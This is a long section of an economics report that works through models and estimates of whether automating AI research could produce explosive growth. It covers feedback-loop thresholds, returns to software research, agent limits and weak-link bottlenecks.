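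### Technologies that improve one another

This report has so far treated technology as a single quantity with a single β. But research in one field often helps another, and returns diminish much faster in some fields than in others. Faster chips, for instance, would let more AI researchers work on drugs, software and chips themselves. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network of such sectors, adding the links between them to Jones's semi-endogenous theory. Without automation, growth in this model is steady, not explosive.

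Two loops connect the sectors. In the technological loop, research produces better AI software and chips, which amount to more AI workers, and some of these do further research. In the economic loop, AI workers raise output, and firms spend part of it on chips to run more AI workers. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are stronger than the drag from diminishing returns. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on the paper, Davidson and colleagues express this condition in dollars, with growth exploding if a dollar spent on running AI models ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

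Checking the condition requires data only on labour's share of income, how fast returns diminish in each technology, and the share of tasks that AI has automated in each sector. Davidson and colleagues take their estimates of the returns to research from Bloom and colleagues and from a study of algorithmic progress by Ho and others. They report three results.

- If AI takes over the same share of tasks in every sector, growth becomes explosive at 13%.
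- At 8%, long-run growth of output doubles.
- Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on an explosion as automating a task in the production of final goods.

A simplified calculation shows how a figure as low as 13% can arise. The number of AI workers equals the efficiency of AI software, times the computing power a dollar buys, times the dollars invested in computing. Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector, and the number of AI workers rises by 1%. Total labour input, human and AI, then rises by f per cent in every sector. This increases the number of AI workers further through four channels.

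| Channel | Further rise in AI workers, % |
| --- | --- |
| Chip research (r = 5) | 5.0 × f |
| Software research (r = 1.2) | 1.2 × f |
| More output, invested in computing | 1.0 × f |
| Other research (r = 1/3), which also raises output | 0.5 × f |
| **Total** | **7.7 × f** |

For chips, r is 5, the inverse of their β of 0.2. The 1.2 for software is an illustrative value. Other research adds 0.5 because TFP rises by a third of f, and output eventually rises 1.5 times as much as TFP. If the total is more than 1%, which happens when f exceeds 1/7.7, or 13%, each round is larger than the last and growth explodes.

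Below the threshold, each round is smaller than the one before, and the rounds add up to a finite multiple of ordinary growth. In this simplified model, long-run growth is (1 − f)/(1 − 7.7·f) times what it would be without AI, where f is the share of tasks AI does. Growth doubles when AI does 7% of tasks, quadruples at about 10% and is more than eleven times as high at 12%. The fuller model of Davidson and colleagues shows the same steep rise with slightly different numbers. It puts more weight on chip research, which counts only five times as much as production in the simplified model.

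### Which estimates the result depends on

Chips account for most of the total in the table. Their r is also the least representative number in the calculation, because hardly any other field that Bloom and colleagues studied has such mild diminishing returns. The next table changes only the returns.

| Returns to research | Share of tasks AI must do for an explosion |
| --- | --- |
| Chips 5, software 1.2, other research 1/3 | 13% |
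| Chips 2.5 | 19% |
| Chips 1/3 | 33% |
| Chips and software 1/3 | 46% |

Chips would have an r of 2.5 if their economic value rose with the square root of their transistor count. The value of 5 could also be too high because, as Trammell and Korinek note, it assumes chip research has not benefited from progress in other industries. If advances in optics and chemistry contributed to the gains, chip researchers alone would get less from each increase in their own effort. Even so, with ordinary returns throughout, the threshold in the simplified model stays below one half, because automation applies to both production and research.

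The more important assumption is about how tasks combine. Davidson and colleagues reach the 13% figure by using the Cobb–Douglas form, following Joseph Zeira's 1998 model of automation. Aghion and colleagues had already criticised that model for predicting that growth rates and capital's share of income rise as automation proceeds. Both were roughly stable over most of the twentieth century, even though machines took over many tasks. Because the model would have wrongly predicted accelerating growth in the past, it is weak support for a 13% threshold in the future. The figure is best read as the least automation that could suffice if human tasks never became a bottleneck.

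### A singularity within six years

The paper's most quoted result comes from a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fit to recent trends in AI. In the simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and a singularity occurs within six years.

In the simplified calculation, the four channels then add up to about 1.5, well above 1, with software research contributing 1.2. Software would be enough on its own if its r exceeded 1, because better AI software lets the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers, so software progress can accelerate without extra computing power. The 5% of automation elsewhere lowers the r that software needs to about 0.7, or to 0.8 if chips had an r of 2.5 instead of 5. Estimates differ on whether AI research meets that condition.

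How fast the explosion would be depends on how fast AI is already improving. Davidson and colleagues report that the stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and that the computing needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. If all software research were automated when progress was at that pace, with λ at 1 and computing power held constant, the software loop alone would reach a singularity in about 5.5 years with an r of 1.2, 10 years with an r of 1.1, and about 19 years with an r of 1.05.

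Small errors in r therefore change the date by a decade or more. Davidson and colleagues say that output may take many decades to diverge in an economy close to the threshold, and they call the six-year result an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calibration. One of them, Anton Korinek, did this work at the University of Virginia and now heads research on the economics of transformative AI at the Anthropic Institute.

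The six-year simulation also leaves out bottlenecks. If human tasks are weak links, adding AI workers makes further AI workers less useful, an effect the column calls "endogenous dampening". Suppose that 1% more AI workers initially raises output by 0.2%, and that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human tasks is one half. After a tenfold increase in AI workers, another 1% raises output by only 0.024%. A feedback loop strong enough to start an explosion would soon become too weak to sustain it.

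Davidson and colleagues regard such bottlenecks as an important part of the economics of AI. They answer that AI can also take over new tasks, which restores its effect on output, and they show that growth can still explode if this happens fast enough. This reply is sound, but it means that a forecast of explosive growth can no longer rest on automating a fixed share of tasks. It must also assume that AI will keep mastering the remaining human tasks quickly.

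Research may also need information that only the wider economy can supply. Trammell and Korinek give the example of AI models, which learned from text on the internet but may need records of what people learn in their jobs to advance further. If so, the scarce input to research would grow with output rather than with the number of AI researchers. The software loop could not then get far ahead of the rest of the economy, and the outcome would again depend on the higher threshold for β or on a large degree of automation in production.

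### Can growth really become infinite?

One objection to explosive growth, listed in Davidson's earlier report for Coefficient Giving, is that the models predict infinite output by a certain date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes this will literally happen. Like Roodman, he expects such a model to stop applying before that date.

Ord's main criticism is that equations of the kind used by Davidson and colleagues make singularities look easier to reach than they are. The equations treat improvement as continuous, so every gain immediately speeds up the next. But an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute anything. If the time this takes, which Ord calls the generation time, cannot fall below some minimum, only a limited number of finite improvements fit into any period, and a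 singularity is impossible however large they are.

He discusses an old example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AIs doing research need two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If building a new generation of computers takes at least three months, the first four doublings still take three years and nine months. After that, speed doubles every three months, so it grows sixteen-fold each year and the growth rate stays constant.

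A minimum generation time thus rules out the singularity in Davidson and colleagues' simulation, but growth could still be explosive by any practical definition. If each generation improves on the last by a growing factor, growth can keep accelerating indefinitely without ever becoming infinite. Ord considers this the normal outcome of a strong feedback loop. He also notes that Davidson and colleagues' model counts only improvements in efficiency, which yield more AI workers of the same ability. Since AI could also become more intelligent, he thinks the model may in that respect understate what is possible.

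## How fast do returns diminish in AI research itself?

Returns diminish much more slowly in AI research than in the economy as a whole. Most estimates of the return to research, r, for software lie between about 0.8 and 2, compared with one third for the whole economy. Software progress could keep accelerating on its own if r were above 1, and the estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. The most direct calibration, from September 2026, suggests that AI does not yet speed up its own research enough to sustain this acceleration, but the result depends on a few poorly measured numbers.

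### Why software needs an r above 1

When AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose AI does all software research and the number of chips is fixed. Research effort R is then proportional to algorithmic efficiency A, and the growth equation g = δ·R^λ·A^(−β) becomes

g ∝ A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. This threshold is higher than the economy-wide one of two thirds because 1% better software gives only 1% more AI researchers, while 1% higher TFP eventually lets the economy buy 1.5% more research machines.

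The table assumes that λ is 1 and that efficiency first doubles in eight months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time taken by the fifth doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3 (whole economy) | Four times as long | 171 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 16 months |
| 1 | The same | 8 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 5 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 2 months |

Returns cannot have diminished as steeply in AI research as in the whole economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If r were one third, that would have taken a 343-million-fold (700³) increase in cumulative research. Even if research effort tripled every year, it would have grown only about 2,200-fold over those seven years.

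Returns may diminish faster as the field matures. For example, researchers can remove duplicated text from the training data only once. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), the research nonprofit Forethought expects r to fall below 1 eventually in any technology, at the latest when the technology nears a physical limit.

### Estimates of r for software

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the number of times efficiency has doubled by the number of times research effort has doubled over the same period. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares this method with more elaborate statistical ones. One of its cases is Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers have improved for years. The computing power Stockfish needed to play at a given level kept falling between 2013 and 2024, with a sudden drop in 2020 when its developers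 added neural networks. The estimated r for computer chess was about 0.83.

Forethought lists similar figures that the research institute Epoch AI, where Erdil and his co-authors worked, produced for other software. They include 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, and 3.5 for problem-solving programs. Later estimates focus on AI. Tadepalli (2026) collects several of them and adds his own in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

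| Estimate | Software | Central r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | AI software | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | AI software | None given | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | AI software | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

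According to Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's range falls to 0.5–2 once they account for the limited computing power available for experiments. Davidson and Houlden also made an upward adjustment because better software makes AI systems more capable as well as cheaper. Based on this evidence, Forethought estimated about a 50% chance that software progress alone would accelerate, leaving aside regulation and other human constraints.

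The six rows of the table are not fully independent, because several of the studies share authors or use the same data on image recognition and language models. The value of r also depends heavily on what counts as research effort. The next table shows r for three measures of effort, using growth rates that Tadepalli reports and assuming that efficiency triples each year.

| Measure of effort | Growth per year | Implied r |
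| --- | --- | --- |
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 1.23-fold | 5.3 |
| OpenAI's staff | 2.3-fold | 1.3 |
| Staff and computing power for experiments | 3.2-fold | 0.96 |

The sector-wide count is probably too broad, since most of those people don't work on frontier AI. Even without it, r falls above or below the threshold depending on which of the other two counts is used.

Erdil and colleagues report that in many of the practical cases they considered, no measure of research effort explained progress significantly better than assuming that effort had no effect. Efficiency and effort have both risen fairly smoothly, and two smooth upward trends will always give a ratio, whether or not one causes the other. An r of 1.2 therefore describes how fast the two grew relative to each other. It predicts the effect of a sudden increase in researchers only if effort drove progress.

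The estimates also come from a period when research teams doubled or tripled in size each year. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that many more researchers could not all work usefully at once, although automated research would still probably lead to an explosion. If duplication lowered λ from 1 to 0.75, an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9.

### Does AI already speed up its own research enough?

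An r above 1 is the condition for a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether progress can already sustain its own acceleration while people still do much of the work. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines results from many AI benchmarks into one scale. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

r × (growth in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of efficiency growth) > 1

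If research is fully automated and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to efficiency, the last two quantities multiply to 1, so the condition is again r > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Staff and computing power at the leading laboratories have each grown about threefold a year too. The return to research, r, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of these inputs, so r is ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1.

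Models trained with more computing power score higher on the ECI, by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power, which may not hold at every scale. Under that assumption, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points (6.5 × ln 3).

**From capability to research.** With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 7 points triple research effort. Each point must therefore raise effort by 1 ÷ 6.5 = 0.154 in logarithms, which Cunningham and colleagues give as 15% (closer to 17% with compounding). Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. By this calculation, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

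The observed productivity gain per point is below the threshold. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. Studies from that time had not established that AI made engineers faster. In April 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came with the 16 points, each point raised productivity by 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Crossing the threshold would have taken a nearly 12-fold gain over the same 16 points.

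Even 9% is probably too high. The fourfold figure is the engineers' own estimate of their productivity gain, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely an overestimate. In a separate survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. The fourfold figure also comes from engineers using Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point gap is based on a different model.

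The survey also measures people's output, whereas research effort includes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If labour's contribution to research is also a third, making people four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold (4^(1/3)), or about 3% per ECI point.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Suppose productivity rose to 1.5 times its starting level over the first ten points, then to four times its starting level over the last six. The gain per point would have risen from about 4% to about 18%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

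### What if efficiency is growing tenfold a year?

The calibration is sensitive to the speed of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues' list of estimates includes one by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who puts efficiency growth across the whole process of building a model at tenfold a year. They do not calculate how this would change their result, but their formula can be used to do so. If research effort still triples each year, r is ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold is 1 ÷ (2.1 × 6.5), or about 7%.

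| Growth of efficiency per year | r | Rise in effort needed per ECI point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The observed 9% would then be enough. But this result requires both the fastest estimate of efficiency growth and the highest estimate of the productivity gain. The next table multiplies the three quantities for different productivity gains over the same 16 points. A value above 1 means a self-sustaining acceleration.

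| Productivity gain | Rise per ECI point | Product if r is 1 | Product if r is 2.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The tenfold estimate also fits poorly with the rest of the calibration. At a slope of 6.5, tenfold growth in efficiency would add 15 points a year, and the usual 4.5-fold growth in training computing power would add another 10. Opus 4.8 came out more than a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it should have scored at least 25 points higher, but it scored only 16 higher. If efficiency grew tenfold and computing power 4.5-fold, the slope must have been about 4.2 or lower, which raises the threshold back to at least 11%.

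Research effort may also have grown more than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. If those agents averaged 5% of research spending, and the rest grew at its usual pace, total effort was growing about 4.5-fold a year. With tenfold efficiency growth, r would then be 1.5 instead of 2.1, and the threshold at the original slope would be 10% instead of 7%.

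The conclusion that AI does not yet improve itself fast enough therefore looks more robust than one might expect given its reliance on a single efficiency estimate. It is much less reliable as a forecast, because all three quantities could change as AI does more of the work.

### When agents run out of improvements they can find

Measuring research effort with one number also implies that enough mediocre researchers can replace one very good one. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) drop that assumption in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, which represents possible improvements as apples on a tree. People can reach every apple given enough time, while AI agents pick faster and more cheaply but can reach only the lower ones.

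If agents can reach a share h of all improvements, the share that nobody has found yet is

h·e^(−a·x − b·y) + (1 − h)·e^(−a·x)

where x is spending on people, y is spending on agents, and a and b are the rates at which they find improvements. Spending on agents reduces only the first term.

Suppose a program has 100 possible improvements, and half of them are within the agents' reach. People have already found 60, half of them within the agents' reach, so 40 are left and agents can reach 20 of those. One run of agents finds 90% of the 20, or 18. If people find a tenth of the remaining improvements each month, they would need nearly six months to find 18. A second run finds 90% of the last 2, which is less than people would find in a month. Two runs therefore replace much less than twice as much human work as one run.

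When people resume work, they again find a tenth of what remains each month. The agents have raised the level of the technology but not its later proportional rate of improvement. A new model with a longer reach would bring another jump. Progress could still look smooth because developers release models often and human discoveries give agents new things to improve.

A company should use agents first and switch to people when another dollar spent on either brings the same gain. If agents can reach half of all improvements and search ten times as fast per dollar as people, the company should switch when agents have found about 89% of the improvements they can reach.

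The best evidence for the model comes from a public competition to train a small language model, similar to GPT-2, as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes in 77 steps. Muon, a new training method invented by people, cut the time by 21%. Two of the contributions from AI systems used standard programming techniques and saved about 1.2% and 0.9%.

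METR later measured the cost of such improvements. According to Cunningham and colleagues, each 1% gain in speed takes about $2,500 of human labour. Agents find their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress nearly stops after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agent data come from a single run, so the exact point where progress stalls is uncertain.

Agents have also made improvements that experts had missed. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a training program he had already tuned himself. About 20 worked, and together they made training about 11% faster. From cases like these, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that an agent in March 2026 was worth between a week and a month of professional work on a well-studied problem.

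Agents could still set off a self-sustaining acceleration if enough improvements lie just above their reach. Suppose one generation of agents extends that reach by 10 points, and the improvements it finds there extend the next generation's reach by 12. If that ratio holds, each step is larger than the last. If the second step is only 8 points, the steps keep shrinking and add up to 50 points. Nobody knows how many improvements lie at each height, so the model explains why agents can do useful research without causing an explosion, but it can't predict when that will change.

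Cunningham and colleagues describe another way progress could surge and then stall. Suppose training a model has two steps with equal costs, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall, but no amount of improvement to that step can more than double overall efficiency.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Tadepalli divides AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks. He finds that software progress accelerates indefinitely only if both improve fast enough.

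AI has to improve in both efficiency and capability, because the tasks that only people can do eventually limit the gains from efficiency, while greater capability spreads the same computing power over more tasks. In the central case, where tasks are only partly interchangeable, unlimited AI labour on half of all tasks would raise research output about sixfold, and on 90% of tasks about 370-fold. If every task were strictly necessary, the limits would be twofold and tenfold.

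Each part has its own return to research, and both have to exceed 1.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year (0.92 in natural logarithms) and research staff about 2.4-fold (0.86). Dividing the first logarithm by the second gives a return of 1.07. This figure depends on how he combines four estimates of efficiency growth.

| What the estimate measures | Growth of efficiency per year | Implied return |
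| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of running AI at a fixed performance | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing power to train language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing power to train image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

He gives the first estimate half the weight because the number of AI researchers depends on what they cost to run. That is sensible, but weighting all four estimates equally would lower the return to 0.92, below the threshold.

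**Capability.** METR measures the time horizon of AI systems. A system with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power. Software alone would then shrink the share of work that only people can do by about 69% a year, while his condition requires about 28%. In logarithms, the first rate is 3.45 times the second, so the return is 3.45.

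Tadepalli then varied all the inputs at random within their likely ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He chose the ranges to cover conflicting studies, so he stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of simulations, and knowing its growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

This ranking conflicts with the apple-picking model, in which AI labour is plentiful and limited ability holds progress back. Tadepalli's high estimate for capability rests on limited evidence. He had only 15 test tasks longer than four hours from which to estimate how work is spread over long tasks. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks. An agent that can do a week-long task of this kind may still be unable to choose a good research direction. But his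 model counts superhuman research judgement only as higher efficiency, so it leaves out one way progress could accelerate.

### The laboratories' own measurements

AI companies report large changes in how they do research, but they measure these changes themselves and mostly count activity instead of progress. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, reports that the lines of code added per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The engineers' own estimate of their productivity gain was only half as large, and more code need not mean proportionally more discoveries. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than Anthropic's researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

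OpenAI has also reported that AI speeds up its internal research, as Tadepalli notes. The tests that the two companies published with their models had more mixed results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but had low success rates on complex debugging problems.

Another of Anthropic's measurements is closer to the data used in growth models. Tadepalli explains that the company divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. Anthropic published only overall shares, not the tasks or their ratings, so he could not use the data in his calibration.

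If the work that Claude leads took no staff time, and everything else took as long as before, researchers could do about 1.35 times as much (1 ÷ 0.74). That is close to the lower end of METR's survey and far below fourfold, but it leaves out the time Claude saves on work that people lead.

They could also test Tadepalli's estimate for capability. If better software causes 46% of automation, as he assumes for time horizons, his condition requires the share of work that only people can do to shrink by about 52% a year through software and computing power together. His figures from METR's tests imply that it shrinks by about 92% a year. If AI instead took over a quarter of that work in six months, equivalent to about 44% a year, the condition would narrowly fail, and capability would hold back an acceleration even if efficiency grew fast enough.

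## Could bottlenecks keep growth slow after research is automated?

Bottlenecks could keep growth slow for decades after machines take over research, but most would delay faster growth rather than prevent it. In the economy as a whole, the main bottleneck is work that machines still do badly. Within research, progress may depend on how many researchers can usefully work at once and how much computing power they have for experiments, but nobody has measured either limit well.

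### Why free software would add only 2%

Jones calculates that if everyone had unlimited free software today, the United States would be only about 2% richer if all other tasks stayed as they are, because software makes up about 2% of its GDP. A hospital with unlimited software, for example, would still need as many nurses and beds as before.

Economists call tasks weak links when other tasks cannot easily replace them, so that the scarcest ones limit total output. According to the Conversable Economist, Michael Kremer's 1993 version of this idea was partly inspired by the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold.

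The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily tasks replace one another. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, firms use about σ per cent more of it relative to the other. Let s be a task's share of spending today and y the amount of it relative to today. Output relative to today is then

output = (sum of s·y^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is one half, this simplifies to

output = 1 ÷ (sum of s/y)

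Ten times as much software gives 1 ÷ (0.02/10 + 0.98), or 1.018, a gain of 1.8%. Unlimited software gives 1 ÷ 0.98, a gain of 2.0%. The first tenfold increase provides most of the benefit because software is hardly scarce after that.

If σ is below 1 and tasks with a combined share s become unlimited, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Jones's 2% figure therefore assumes that σ is one half.

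| Share of spending on the unlimited tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The value of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, hardly matters for software but matters a great deal once AI can do most work. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use 0.3. They cite estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, most of which lie between 0.3 and 0.7. σ should be lower than those estimates, because they include firms' ability to switch tasks from workers to machines.

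These calculations leave out what happens to displaced workers. Suppose AI takes over all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, and σ is 0.3. Output rises by 19% if the displaced workers do no other work. If physical work employs as many people as cognitive work did, and the displaced workers move into it and are just as good at it, the labour available for physical work doubles and output rises by about 48%. That gain is much larger, but it would be a one-time rise in output and would not raise growth permanently.

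### Computing power and the 2% growth rate

Weak links can explain why growth stayed near 2% a year while computing power increased 100 million-fold. Computers became extremely good at some tasks, but the tasks they could not do limited output. Jones gives the example of radiologists. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training them. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

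Computer owners' share of national income fits this explanation. It rose to about 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 3.0%, even though there are now far more computers. When σ is below 1 and an input becomes more plentiful, its price falls faster than its quantity rises, so its share of income shrinks.

But computers' share has fallen surprisingly little. If computers had kept doing the same tasks and σ were one half, a hundredfold rise in computing would have cut their share from 4.3% to about 0.04%. They must have taken over new tasks as they got cheaper. So how fast machines take over new tasks matters at least as much as how good they are at the tasks they already do. Jones and Tonetti try to measure that speed.

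### How much of past growth came from machines?

Jones and Tonetti assume that either a worker or a machine can do each task, and that firms choose whichever is cheaper. A firm gains nothing at the moment it switches to a machine, because the two then cost the same. The gain comes later, as machines improve faster than people. If they improve 3.6% a year faster, then 20 years after the switch the machine does the task for about half of what a worker would cost.

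They write this as

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's income share × machines' lead

Baseline growth is people's improvement at individual tasks plus any other source of TFP growth, such as better products. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the formula gives roughly 1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%, so almost all TFP growth came from machines getting better.

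The baseline is so low because automation makes workers look more productive than they are. As machines take over tasks, the same number of workers concentrates on fewer tasks, and with σ below 1 this raises output per worker even if nobody gets better at anything. Jones and Tonetti start from growth in labour's effective productivity of 2.3% a year and subtract this effect, which is the yearly fall in the share of tasks done by people, 1.7%, divided by 1 − σ:

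2.3 − 1.7/0.7 ≈ −0.1

The result is an upper limit on baseline growth, assuming that firms automate tasks that use at least an average amount of labour.

| | TFP growth, % a year | Baseline, at most | Machines' lead, at least | Capital's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private business, 1950–2023 | 1.2 | −0.1 | 3.6 | 0.35 |
| Agriculture, 1950–2021 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 0.57 |
| Computer industry, 1987–2017 | 12.8 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 0.41 |

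Jones and Tonetti also ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. They find that private business would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth. Machines would have become very good at the third of tasks they already did, but the other two thirds would have held output back.

The speed of automation is the least reliable input. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and judge how far each was automated in different years. According to its answers, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation was really half as fast, the machines' lead falls from at least 3.6% a year to at least 0.1%, and the data no longer show that machines drove growth. This division of past growth therefore depends on ChatGPT's answers, although the general finding that weak links exist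 does not.

### Growth when machines do research as well

To model future growth, Jones and Tonetti add the feedback loop between output and research. In their model, new ideas make machines better at every task, and people slightly better too, so firms automate more tasks. The model assumes that research uses the same mix of workers and machines as the rest of the economy, so research is automated at the same pace as production. The idea production function uses the standard estimates for the whole economy, λ = 1 and β = 3.

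They simulate two scenarios. In one, machines keep improving 3.6% a year faster than people, as they have historically. In the other, which Jones calls "Moore's Law everywhere", machines throughout the economy improve 9.5% a year faster than people, as they have in the computer industry.

**The historical pace.** In the March 2026 draft, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In slides Jones presented in May, growth is slightly faster and the gain is 15%.

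Growth is much faster under **Moore's Law everywhere**, and the growth figures changed more between the two versions. The slides don't date their figures, but they follow the same pattern as the March draft. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, also dates the 13% to 2040.

| Growth, % a year | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March draft | 4.2 | 6.1 | 9.6 |
| May slides | 4.7 | 7.3 | 13.0 |

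In the May figures, income per person in 2040 is about three times what it would be with constant 2% growth. In the March draft, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

The simulation reaches 13% growth in 2040, but it starts in 2020 with growth already above 4%. American output per hour has actually grown by only 2.2% a year since the end of 2019. If machines everywhere began to improve at the computer industry's pace in 2026, the same path would reach 13% in about 2046.

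The calculation also includes less than the scenario's name suggests. It uses the machines' 9.5% lead from the computer industry but omits that industry's baseline growth of up to 9% a year. If every industry really progressed like computers, the economy would grow much faster than 4.7% from the start.

Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last tasks. In one version machines eventually do everything, in another people always keep 3% of tasks, and in the third the human share approaches zero without reaching it. At the historical pace, the three versions give almost identical growth for 75 years. After that, growth explodes in the first version and falls towards 0.5% a year in the second, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their tasks.

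If machines keep taking over tasks, weak links therefore only delay the acceleration in growth. They prevent lasting fast growth only if people must always do some essential tasks.

### How close is the slow scenario to an explosion?

In the third version, the feedback between automation and research comes down to one number:

Φ = r × (people's gain + machines' gain × K/(1 − K))

The gains are the percentages by which people and machines improve at their tasks when ideas increase by 1%, K is capital's share of income, about 0.36, and r is the return to research, here one third. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. The gain for people is 0.5% in both scenarios. The gain for machines is 4.1% at the historical pace, which gives a Φ of 0.95, and 10% under Moore's Law everywhere, which gives a Φ of 2.06.

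The slow scenario, in which Φ is 0.95, is very close to the threshold of 1, above which growth eventually explodes. Φ would be above 1 if β were below 2.85 instead of 3, and estimates of β for the whole economy are far too imprecise to distinguish 2.85 from 3. With population growing by 1% a year, long-run growth is Φ/(1 − Φ) per cent, which is 19% a year when Φ is 0.95, but the economy moves towards that rate so slowly that growth in 2075 is still only 2.5%.

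The simulations are better evidence about the next few decades than about the long run, but even the near-term results are provisional. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti put output in 2060 at 19% above trend, and growth reached at least 5% within 75 years in every version. They warned that their estimates of automation from ChatGPT were the weakest part of their results.

### Could automation speed up suddenly?

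Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will keep some tasks, such as calming a patient with dementia at night or rewiring an old building, for at least several decades. McCluskey accepts most of the reasoning about weak links but thinks people will stop being the weak links much sooner. He predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at any of these tasks that growth requires, and he expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

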